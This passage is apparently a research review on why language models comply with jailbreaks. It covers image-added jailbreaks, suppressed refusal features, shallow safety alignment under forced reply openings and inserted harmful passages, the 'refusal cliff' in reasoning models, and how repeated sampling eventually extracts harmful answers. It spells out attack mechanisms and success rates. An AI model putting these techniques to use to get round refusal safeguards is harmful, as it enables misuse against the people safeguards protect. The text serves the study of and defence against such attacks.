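The same disagreement exists over models that accept images. Adding an image can make such a model comply with a request it would refuse as text alone. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, even a blank image raised the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests by 28%. Earlier studies concluded that the model fails to recognise the harm, but they mostly used examples in which the text was neutral and the harmful content was in the image.

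Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, objected that those studies changed the text and the image together. They noted that a picture can show a bomb much more clearly than fraud. They kept the text openly harmful and studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B. The activations formed three groups, for harmless requests, refused harmful requests and successful jailbreaks. The direction with the most variation separated harmless from harmful requests, and the direction with the second most separated refusals from jailbreaks. Many of the harmful answers contained warnings about risk or illegality.

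Wei and colleagues conclude that an image pushes the model into a distinct state in which it recognises harm but does not refuse. They measured the push as

s = (activation with image − activation without image)·d

where d is a vector of length 1 that points from the average refused request to the average jailbreak. This shift was larger for jailbreaks than for refusals and close to zero for harmless requests. It also grew, along with the success rate, as the researchers removed noise from harmful images, and subtracting the shift made the models safer.

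This is good evidence of a refusal failure when the text is openly harmful. It is weaker evidence when only the image shows the harm, because the model could more easily fail to detect it. Jailbreaks could also form a separate group partly because of their topics, if the models refuse some subjects more reliably than others.

### Features that context switches off

A harm signal can also be weak because other activity in the model holds it down. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, studied this using transcoders, which break an MLP's calculation into thousands of features. About 99% of the features are inactive on any given prompt. Some are inactive because nothing in the prompt drives them. Others receive input that would activate them, but active features with negative connections suppress them. The total suppression of a feature is

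γ = sum of |w| × a over the active features that suppress it

where w is the strength of each connection and a is the activity of the suppressing feature. Two suppressors with activities 3 and 2 and connections of −1 and −0.5 give γ = 3 + 1 = 4.

Swain and Dutta first searched for features that refusals depend on. Switching off the most important one stopped between 54% and 83% of the refusals tested, depending on the model. This is much more than switching off most single attention heads does, although the researchers only counted prompts on which the feature was active. They then compared refused requests with jailbreaks, which were rewritten versions of the same requests that succeeded. In Qwen3-1.7B, suppression of the top-ranked feature quadrupled in the jailbreak and its activity fell by 80%. In Qwen3-8B, six of the ten features were more suppressed and less active in the jailbreak,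 while the other four became more active.

Suppression can also cause compliance without any change to the prompt. Multiplying the activity of a feature's suppressors by eight turned 29% of refusals into compliance, compared with 5% for random features from the same layers. Weakening the suppressors on a jailbroken prompt, or restoring the feature, seldom brought the refusal back, so a successful jailbreak must usually disable more than one feature.

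These findings don't fully support either hypothesis. The input that should activate the feature is still present, so the model retains some information about the harm, but a probe that reads only active features could miss it. In Qwen3-8B, the candidate features were all in the last seven of 36 layers, where MLPs contribute most to refusals, so suppressing these features may affect refusal more than recognition.

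### What harmfulness probes may be reading

The argument that jailbroken models recognize harm but fail to refuse depends on probes and directions that measure harmfulness itself. They might instead pick up the topic, wording or structure of harmful prompts. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a study of how such directions develop during training, cites a 2025 paper by Wang and others for this problem. High accuracy on prompts similar to the training examples does not rule it out.

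If the harmful training prompts are short commands about weapons and hacking, and the harmless ones are chatty questions about travel, a probe could separate them perfectly by vocabulary or length. It would wrongly flag a short command to kill a frozen program and miss a chatty request for help with fraud. Chua and colleagues took their harmful and harmless prompts from two different collections, so their directions could have this weakness.

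Swain and Dutta found that a standard direction, the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, performed close to chance on a large and varied collection of prompts. They scored it by the probability that a random refused harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. The direction scored 0.546 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.453 in Qwen3-8B. A probe that also took suppression into account scored 0.788 and 0.719, so the simple direction missed some information about harm that was present.

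A probe that responds to vocabulary rather than harm could give misleading evidence for either hypothesis. It would still detect a harm signal under roleplay, which leaves the dangerous words of the request in place, but not under a coding disguise, which changes or scatters them. Much of the difference between types of jailbreak could in principle come from wording alone.

Several results suggest that the harmfulness direction tracks more than wording. Zhao and colleagues' steering along this direction changed the model's answer about whether a request was harmful, which a direction that tracked only wording should not do. Latent Guard also detected most of their persuasion prompts, even though these rephrase the request. Chowdhury and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones matched for topic and form, although each pair must still differ in some words, and nobody outside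 the study checked the harmless versions.

*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tests whether harmfulness can be separated from the model's response in diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked reply and fill it in over several steps. A classifier applied to the reply positions before any words appeared found a signal related to harmfulness whether the model went on to refuse or comply. But a tenth of the harmless requests that the model refused scored above 0.91 out of 1, so the classifier was probably picking up some refusal as well as harm.

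### Which hypothesis fits which jailbreak

The evidence supports different hypotheses for different types of jailbreak.

| Type of jailbreak | Better-supported hypothesis | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Roleplay and personas | Refusal failure | The dangerous words stay in the prompt |
| Persuasion | Mostly refusal failure | About a quarter of cases in Qwen2 look like recognition failures |
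| Image added to openly harmful text | Refusal failure | Jailbroken and refused requests may differ in topic |
| Further training to accept harmful requests | Refusal failure | Depends on the same harmfulness measure before and after training |
| Repeated rewriting | Recognition failure, at least until the reply begins | The refusal signal was high, yet the model complied |
| Request disguised as code | Recognition failure | Directions from ordinary prompts may not detect harm in code |
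| Optimised text | Unclear | Studies find a weaker refusal signal, a weaker harm signal or both |

A forced opening is a refusal failure because it leaves the request unchanged and affects only the reply. The roleplay results come from single prompts, and a persona that develops over a long conversation could work differently.

How much a jailbreak lowers the harm signal depends on the model as well as the type of jailbreak. Ball and colleagues found that the same jailbreaks lowered it strongly in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B. A detector like Latent Guard should therefore work best against roleplay and persuasion, but its accuracy on one model is a poor predictor of its accuracy on another.

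## At what point in a reply is refusal decided?

A forced opening can get a harmful answer without changing a word of the request, so whether a model refuses must depend on its reply so far as well as on the prompt. The refusal probability B(x) covers only replies that the model writes from the beginning. A fuller version takes the start of the reply into account:

B(x, y₁…yₖ) = the probability that the model goes on to refuse prompt x, given that its reply already begins with the tokens y₁ to yₖ

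With k = 0, this is the ordinary B(x). B(x) can be close to 1 even if the value drops much lower once the reply starts with a few words of agreement. In that case, the prompt starts well inside the refusal region but leaves it within a few tokens.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025) that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. One sign is how uniformly refusals begin. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT opened with a single phrase 96.7% of the time.

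Starting a reply with such a phrase can make even a base model look safe. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues forced its replies to begin with a refusal phrase, the figure fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the base version of Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Base models are trained on a great deal of text in which people decline to do something and then don't do it. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by making the refusal phrase likely, since the base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun.

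To find out whether training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared instruct models with their base models one token at a time. They collected harmful answers to the 330 instructions from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position in these answers, they took the probabilities p that the instruct model gave to every possible next token, and the probabilities q from the base model, and computed the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

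KL = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

The divergence is 0 when the two models make identical predictions, and grows as they differ. Suppose only two tokens are possible, a refusal word and an ordinary word. If the base model gives the refusal word a probability of 10% and the instruct model gives it 90%, then

KL = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.9) = 1.76

If the probabilities are 50% and 52%, the divergence is less than 0.001.

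In both the Llama and Gemma pairs, the instruct model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer is under way, the two models predict the next token in much the same way.

Llama-2-7B-Chat fits this pattern. Its attack success rate was close to zero when the model wrote its own opening, 42.1% when the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, 51.5% with 10 tokens and 57.0% with 40. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens. But the model still avoided a harmful answer in 43% of cases with 40 tokens in place, so its protection is mostly, but not entirely, "shallow".

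Qi and colleagues use the same idea to explain other jailbreaks. Optimisation algorithms usually search for a string that makes an agreeing opening more probable. Repeated sampling may succeed when the model happens not to open with its usual refusal phrase. Howard and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fit this last explanation less well, because when higher temperatures broke up the standard opening, the model mostly refused in other words.

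### Training on recoveries

The probability of a harmful reply h is a product:

P(h | x) = P(first token of h | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token)

Training can make a reply very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. If that probability is 0.001 and the probability of the rest given the first token is 0.9, the model will almost never produce the reply on its own, but someone who supplies the first token will get the rest 90% of the time.

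Qi and colleagues therefore trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover when a reply starts harmfully. Each of their 256 safety examples contained a harmful request, a harmful reply and a refusal. They trained the model to refuse immediately in half of the cases, and after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful reply in the other half. The delayed refusals make the text incoherent, since it switches to an apology in the middle of an instruction. They also included ordinary requests with the model's original answers to preserve its behaviour elsewhere.

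| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training lowered the model's score on a test of general helpfulness only slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5, and changed its scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming by at most 1.3 points. It also increased the model's divergence from the base model at later tokens. The training helped less against optimised text, which may work partly by means other than changing the opening of the reply.

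The first few tokens also help explain why further training removes refusals so quickly. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after only six weight updates, and the model's predictions changed most at the start of the reply. Recovery training did not prevent this. Penalising changes to the model's predictions, heavily for the first five tokens and lightly for the rest, worked much better. After training on the harmful examples, the attack success rate in Llama-2-7B-Chat was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it. In Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. However, the heavy penalty protects replies that the model begins itself, and a forced opening would skip those tokens.

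Other remedies act while the model is writing. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2025) introduces a reset token that lets the model discard an unsafe passage it has begun. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) observe that safety training is concentrated in the markers that open the model's turn. Their defence, *Any-Depth Alignment*, uses these markers to let the model refuse at any point in a reply. Developers can also vary how the refusals in the training data begin.

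### Why training changes only the start

Qi and colleagues argue that refusal depends on how a reply opens because of the way developers train models to refuse. People who write example refusals do not start helping and then change their minds, so supervised training contains no examples of a model refusing after a harmful opening. In reinforcement learning, the grader scores replies the model writes itself, so a model that almost always opens with a refusal is rarely penalised for what it would write after a harmful opening.

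Li and Kim (2025) argue for a different cause in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*. They say existing methods assume that a model will learn to reason about safety without being told to, just by learning which requests to refuse.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to how language models learn. Their explanation depends on autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model to continue whatever the text so far has begun. By their definition, a base model has this property on a set of texts if, for every text in the set and every ε > 0, there is a position t_c such that

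P(next token of the text | all tokens before it) > 1 − ε at every position after t_c

In other words, once enough of the text is in place, the model is nearly certain of each token that follows.

This affects how much a model can learn from each token of a refusal. In supervised training, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a refusal's first word has a probability of 0.1 in the base model and a later word has a probability of 0.99, the push is 0.9 on the first and only 0.01 on the later one. Training then changes the first few words and leaves the later predictions almost as they were. Lyu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, later predictions stay close to the base model's throughout supervised training, and also throughout training with a common method that uses pairs of better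 and worse replies.

The assumptions are stronger than the evidence for them. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to successive tokens in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues reasonably point out that this is high for ordinary language, where a thought can be put in many ways. But at p = 0.5 the push is still 0.5, more than half its value at p = 0.1, and the limit in their proof is no tighter than one that holds for any model. The measurements support a milder claim, that a model learns less from later tokens than from early ones.

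### Harmful text later in a reply

If models are autoregressively consistent, meaning that they continue whatever they have begun, a short harmful passage should redirect a reply wherever it appears, even after a long stretch of refusal. Shallow alignment alone does not predict this weakness beyond the start of the reply.

Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting a passage from a harmful answer at a random point in a refusal and letting the model continue. The attack requires the same control over the reply as a forced opening. It succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-IT, and longer passages generally raised the success rate.

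They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further in three ways. The first used plain refusals, the second used recoveries from forced openings, as Qi and colleagues had proposed, and the third used recoveries from harmful passages inserted into refusals. For each example of the third kind, they tried 32 positions and chose the one from which the model was most likely to continue the harmful text.

| Further training | Inserted passage of 25 tokens | Inserted passage of 100 tokens | Forced opening of 25 tokens | Forced opening of 100 tokens |
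|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Recoveries from forced openings | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Recoveries from inserted passages | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Training on forced openings gave substantial protection against inserted passages, but much less than training on the passages themselves. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT showed the same contrast. In Gemma, however, the model trained on inserted passages did worse against forced openings at every length. At 100 tokens, forced openings succeeded 29.2% of the time against this model, compared with 22.6% against the one trained on forced openings. Both kinds of recovery training used harmful text of 50 tokens, and a forced opening twice as long still worked about a fifth of the time in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each method seems to protect best against disturbances like those in its training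 data.

Consistency only partly explains why the inserted passages work. A model that continues what it has begun should also continue a refusal, and in this experiment the reply contains both a refusal and an inserted passage. The definition covers only texts that are consistent from start to finish, so it can't be used to predict which of two conflicting beginnings the model will continue. The results suggest that how recent the text is matters more than how much of it there is on either side.

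Park and Kim (2026), in *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety*, also find that a few tokens inserted at any step can change how safely a model continues, and they treat shallow alignment as a special case of this. How closely a model's activations matched refusal directions did not predict how well it withstood the inserted tokens. A few tokens may therefore be enough to move an activation out of the refusal region even when it appears to be well inside. Like Lyu and colleagues, they trained models on replies with simulated disturbances in the middle, which also improved resistance to attacks on the opening.

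### What a forced opening does inside the model

Kwon's main experiment forced each reply to begin with a short phrase of agreement, then counted refusals of harmful prompts by matching common refusal phrases. Kwon also searched for a single refusal direction in small Qwen2.5 models, with mixed results.

| Model | Refusals without forced opening | Refusals with forced opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% |
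| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 24% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 100% | 15% |

A reply without a refusal phrase could still be harmless. Kwon checked 48 such replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B and found harmful content in 45. Words of agreement are not enough to produce harmful content. When the forced opening agreed to write a poem instead, the model hardly ever refused, but it gave no harmful instructions.

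When Qwen2.5-1.5B answered harmful prompts, a probe on the last token of the prompt still gave those prompts an average harm score of 0.975 out of 1, compared with 0.055 for harmless prompts. The forced opening can't affect this score, because the model computes the activation that the probe reads before it processes any of the reply. The harm signal was strong before the reply began, so the model detected the harm in these prompts but failed to refuse them.

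The signal still has some influence on the outcome. With a weaker forced opening, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful prompts and answered the other 29. Depending on the layer, a randomly chosen refused prompt had a higher harm score than a randomly chosen answered one 63% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Under the stronger opening, the model answered almost every prompt and the score made no difference.

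Forcing the opening of a reply therefore cannot affect a monitor that reads only the prompt. Kwon's probe caught every harmful prompt in the test without flagging any of the ordinary harmless ones. But it was trained on prompts in the same style, and it gave harmful prompts from another collection an average score of only 0.49.

### Restoring refusal in the first part of the reply

If the harm signal is strong at the prompt but doesn't affect the reply, adding it to the reply might bring the refusal back. Kwon tested this on 100 harmful prompts by adding the harmfulness direction to the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B at different positions in the reply, with the forced opening still in place.

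| Where Kwon added the harmfulness direction | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Whole window | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| First position only | 9% |

The window consisted of the forced opening and the next 18 tokens, so its first half ended about seven tokens after the forced words. The experiment shows that the start of this window matters much more than the end, but it doesn't cover the second half of a full-length answer. The forced words mattered most. When Kwon changed only the tokens that the model had generated, refusals stayed at 3% or below.

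Some of the effect would come from disturbing the model in any direction. In a related test, the harmfulness direction restored 48% of refusals. Random directions of the same length restored 14% on average, though some restored as many as 60%. The wording of the opening also matters. Refusals returned in 86% of cases after a very short opening, but in no more than 12% after a long one that committed the model to a detailed answer.

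Kwon got better results with a richer signal, the difference between the model's average activations early in a normal refusal and those under the forced opening. Adding this difference back during the attack raised refusals on new prompts from almost none to 74% when applied to the first half of the window, and to 78% when applied throughout. A random vector of the same length restored none. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 12% to 18%. In Phi-3-mini, the method restored 69% of refusals.

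This vector comes from positions where the model is already writing a refusal, so it may encode the wording of a refusal as well as the decision to refuse. The result still shows that a forced opening doesn't remove the model's ability to refuse, and that the model can return to refusing if the change is made early enough.

### The base-model control

A forced opening might work by switching off something that safety training had built, or simply by giving the model a sentence to finish. To distinguish these explanations, Kwon blocked attention from the early tokens of the reply to the forced words, so that the forced words could no longer directly influence how the model processed those tokens.

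In the instruct version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised refusals from 3% to 24% and reduced the share of replies with harmful instructions from 51% to 18%. Blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt had almost no effect, and the same was true of blocking attention to the forced words later in the reply.

Kwon repeated the experiment on the base version, which has no safety training to switch off. Blocking the forced words reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking other parts of the prompt left it at 64%. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, harmful content fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% for the control. The base models depended on the forced words as the instruct model did, so most of the effect must come from the ordinary tendency to continue a text. The experiment is good evidence for autoregressive consistency and does not depend on the assumptions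 in Lyu and colleagues' proof.

Safety training matters once the block weakens the influence of the forced words. The instruct model then moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did. Kwon concludes that the model falls back on refusal when the forced opening loses its influence.

These results come mostly from very small models. Kwon ran the full set of interventions only on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini. In the instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B, a quarter of refusals persisted despite the forced opening, and blocking attention reduced harmful content but did not clearly restore refusals. Even in the smallest model, three quarters of the replies still contained no refusal after the block, so direct attention to the forced words is only one of the ways they affect the reply.

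### Models that reason before they answer

An ordinary chat model has to either refuse or comply by the first words of its reply, where its late MLPs make refusal words more likely. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often hundreds of tokens long, before its answer, so refusal could be decided before the reasoning starts, during it or at the start of the answer.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025, revised 2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open models. Three had learned to reason through distillation, or training on text written by a larger model. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning and was also trained specifically to reason about safety rules. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, the researchers generated five chains of thought, then five answers from each chain. They used the StrongREJECT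 rule to score every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

If refusal were decided before the reasoning began, the scores should not depend on which chain of thought the answers followed. To test this, the researchers compared the standard deviation of all 25 scores for a prompt with that of the five scores that shared a chain of thought.

| Model | Average standard deviation for the same prompt | Average for the same prompt and reasoning |
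|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The drop exaggerates the effect of the reasoning, because five scores show less spread on average than 25. If a model complied with a prompt 4% of the time whatever its reasoning, the average standard deviation would still halve, from about 0.15 for 25 answers to 0.075 for five. The difference in sample size can't explain the much larger drop in GPT-OSS-20B. It also can't explain the results for a group of prompts in every model, where the reasoning clearly decided the outcome because some chains of thought led to refusal every time and others to compliance every time.

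To find out where in the reasoning this happened, Yamaguchi and colleagues tested two of the models on 32 such prompts each. They kept the first sentence of a chain of thought and had the model write the rest ten times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcomes usually stopped varying early, often after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, they settled gradually as the reasoning went on.

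The wording of the first sentence could affect compliance even when its meaning hardly changed. For one request about identity theft, the researchers fixed different opening sentences and generated 15 answers from each. The average compliance score was 0.98 when the opening presented the question as one the model itself was trying to work out, and 0 when it attributed the question to someone else. The same two sentences gave scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from the same larger model.

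This looks very much like shallow alignment moved to the start of the reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distilled models may have learned to imitate the form of deliberation without its full function. GPT-OSS-20B differs from the distilled models in size, safety training and how it learned to reason, so the comparison can't show which of these makes its decisions more gradual. The sentence-by-sentence results also cover only prompts on which the models were inconsistent. When a request is clearer, a model might decide before it starts to reason.

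Removing a refusal direction increased compliance with harmful requests in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original value.

### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked at activations during the reasoning instead of sampling answers. They trained a probe on the activation at the final token of each example to tell refusals of harmful requests from ordinary answers to harmless ones. The probe was more than 95% accurate with only 256 training examples. They then applied it to every token of the prompt and the reasoning, and called its output, a probability between 0 and 1, the refusal score.

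In models that did badly on safety tests, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the score rose as the model processed a harmful request and stayed high through most of the reasoning. It then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, which close the reasoning and lead into the answer. Yin and colleagues call this drop, which was larger in deeper layers, the refusal cliff. Safer models, including the Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models, had little or no cliff, and some of their scores rose towards the end.

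When the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, the cliff became smaller and the model refused more often. Other work has found that long reasoning about unrelated matters can weaken the refusal signal.

Since the closing tokens are nearly the same in every reply, the drop must come from information that attention brings in from earlier in the text. Yin and colleagues used the probe to measure how far each attention head pushed the score up or down at the cliff. A small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed it down strongly. When they switched off the 3% of heads that lowered the score most, the attack success rate fell below 10%. That is a large effect for so few heads, since removing a single head rarely changes how an ordinary chat model behaves. They warn that switching off many heads can make the generated text break down, and that the same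 heads may serve other purposes.

They also used the cliff to choose training examples. From about 40,000 safety examples, they selected the 700 on which the score fell furthest. Training on these reduced the attack success rate on direct harmful requests from 32.0% to 5.0% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the Qwen-7B version. Training on the full set reduced the rates slightly further, to 2.5% and 1.0%. The models could probably already recognise harmful requests to some extent, since 700 examples would hardly be enough to teach this from nothing. But the main comparison does not include 700 examples chosen at random, so using the cliff to select them may have contributed less to the result than it appears.

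Yin and colleagues interpret the high score during reasoning as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. Their probe can't establish this, because all its examples of refusals came from harmful requests and all its examples of ordinary answers came from harmless ones. It could be measuring harmfulness instead. The cliff would then be the point where the model stops representing the harm and starts on its answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues' results make this interpretation more plausible for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. If the first sentence of the reasoning often settles that the model will comply, a high score in the middle is unlikely to be a decision to refuse. However, the two studies used different prompts, and nobody has yet tracked the score on requests whose outcome was fixed that early.

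## How often does the same request get a different answer?

A chat model that receives the same harmful request twenty times gives different kinds of answers for about a quarter of requests. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured this by sending 876 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. At each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, each model answered every request five times, using a different random seed (the number that determines the random choices in sampling) each time. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

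The study's stability index for a request is

stability index = number of replies with the most common label / total number of replies

If a model refuses 14 times, complies partly 4 times and complies fully twice, the index is 14/20 = 0.7. An index of 1 means the label never changed, and the lowest possible value with three labels is about 1/3. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8.

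| Model | Replies that were refusals | Requests whose label changed (all 20 replies) | Label changed at temperature 0 (5 replies) | Label changed at temperature 1 (5 replies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Between 18% and 28% of requests changed label at least once, but only 7% to 12% were unstable by Larsen's definition, so many of the requests that changed label did so only occasionally. Qwen 3 8B refused most often and also changed its label on the most requests, so a model that refuses often does not necessarily refuse consistently.

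Much of the variation involves partial compliance, which is hard to score. Counting partial compliance as refusal cuts the average share of requests whose label changed from 24.9% to 11.4%.

Averaged over the four models, the share of requests that changed label rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. The answers did not become more harmful. Full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, possibly because the replies were less coherent. The pattern may depend on the model and prompts, since *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that failures rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1.

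Replies vary even at temperature 0, which means greedy decoding and should give the same reply every time. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%. The likely cause is that graphics processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the replies diverge from there. Under greedy decoding, the refusal probability B(x) is therefore only approximately 0 or 1.

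### How much of the variation comes from the judge

Some of the label changes are mistakes by the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, but the judge gave mixed labels to the replies for 9 of those requests. So at least 9 of Qwen's 81 label changes at that temperature came from the judge.

The true number could be much higher. If the judge were as inconsistent on the other requests, its inconsistency alone would change the label on about 51 of the 876. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge gave mixed labels to only 1 of 643 requests with identical replies, so this source of error matters much less for that model.

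A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. When Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, the share of requests that changed label fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This filter also removes replies that really are borderline, so the difference is not an estimate of judge error.

### Copyright and self-harm

How much the answers vary depends heavily on the subject. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword. The 112 requests about copyright had a mean stability index of 0.568, and 89% of them were unstable. The models often complied with these requests, perhaps because it is unclear whether reproducing a copyrighted text counts as harm. The 15 requests about self-harm had a mean index of 0.990, and none was unstable.

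Most of the copyright requests lie near the boundary of the refusal region or outside it, while the self-harm requests lie well inside. Sorting by keyword is crude, though, and 15 requests is a small sample.

Larsen also checked how well a few replies represent all 20. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply had the same label as the majority for 92.5% of requests, compared with 95.1% for three replies and 97.8% for ten. Matching the majority is a lenient test of safety, however, because a request that the model refuses 19 times and answers once counts as a refusal, even though somebody who keeps asking will eventually get the answer.

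### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 2% and K = 50, this is 1 − 0.98^50 = 64%. But the calculation assumes that every request has the same p. Suppose instead that half of the requests never succeed and the other half succeed 4% of the time. The average is still 2%, but the share of requests that succeed at least once in 50 attempts is now

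½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0.96^50) = 43.5%

The table compares three sets of requests that would all show a 2% success rate in a test with one attempt each.

| How the 2% is distributed | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| Half succeed 4% of the time, half never | 2% | 17% | 43.5% | 50% |
| One request in 50 always succeeds, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

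For a given average success rate, variation between requests always lowers the share that eventually succeed, because repeat successes on the same request don't add to that share. The average alone is therefore not enough to predict what a persistent attacker will achieve.

Larsen's results look more like the lower rows of the table than the top one. Of 3,504 combinations of model and request, only 454 produced any full compliance in 20 attempts, and in about half of those 454 the model complied at least half the time. Twenty attempts are too few to show that a model will always refuse a request. A request that gets compliance 2% of the time has a 67% chance of getting none in 20 attempts.

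Repeating a request more times can reveal such cases. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B at temperature 0.8, without a jailbreak. None succeeded when sent once. When each was sent 100 times, all 50 succeeded as judged by keyword matching, and half succeeded as judged by Qwen3-30B using the StrongREJECT instructions. They describe this as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion" of unsafe behaviour.

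The judge's errors accumulate over repeated attempts in the same way. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of harmless replies, 63% of requests will get at least one false success in 100 attempts. Some of the replies in this experiment were incoherent or off topic, so even the 50% may be too high.

### A trap model of repeated attempts

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, proposes a formula for how p varies between prompts. It describes an attack that sends many slightly altered copies of a harmful prompt and keeps any reply that complies. The idea comes from the physics of glass, in which a particle stays in a trap until random thermal motion carries it over a barrier. Here the trap is refusal, and sampling temperature plays the part of heat. The chance that a copy gets a harmful reply is

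p = e^(−α − η/T), up to a maximum of 1

where α is a barrier that belongs to the prompt, η is an extra barrier that varies randomly from copy to copy, and T is the temperature. With α = 3 and η = 1, the chance is e^(−4) = 1.8% at T = 1 and e^(−5) = 0.7% at T = 0.5. Temperature affects only the part of the barrier that comes from η. Using data from T = 1 alone, Biroli predicted success rates at four other temperatures with about a quarter of the error of a formula in which temperature affects the whole barrier.

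Five numbers describe a model under a given kind of alteration: the average and spread of α across prompts, the average and spread of the typical size of η (on a logarithmic scale), and the correlation between the two barriers.

Combining the two barriers gives each prompt one effective barrier E, defined so that an attempt succeeds with average probability e^(−E). An attacker needs about e^E attempts, or roughly 20 if E = 3 and 1,100 if E = 7. After 1,000 attempts, the model has answered nearly all the prompts with low barriers, and the success rate depends on how many prompts have barriers of about 7 or more.

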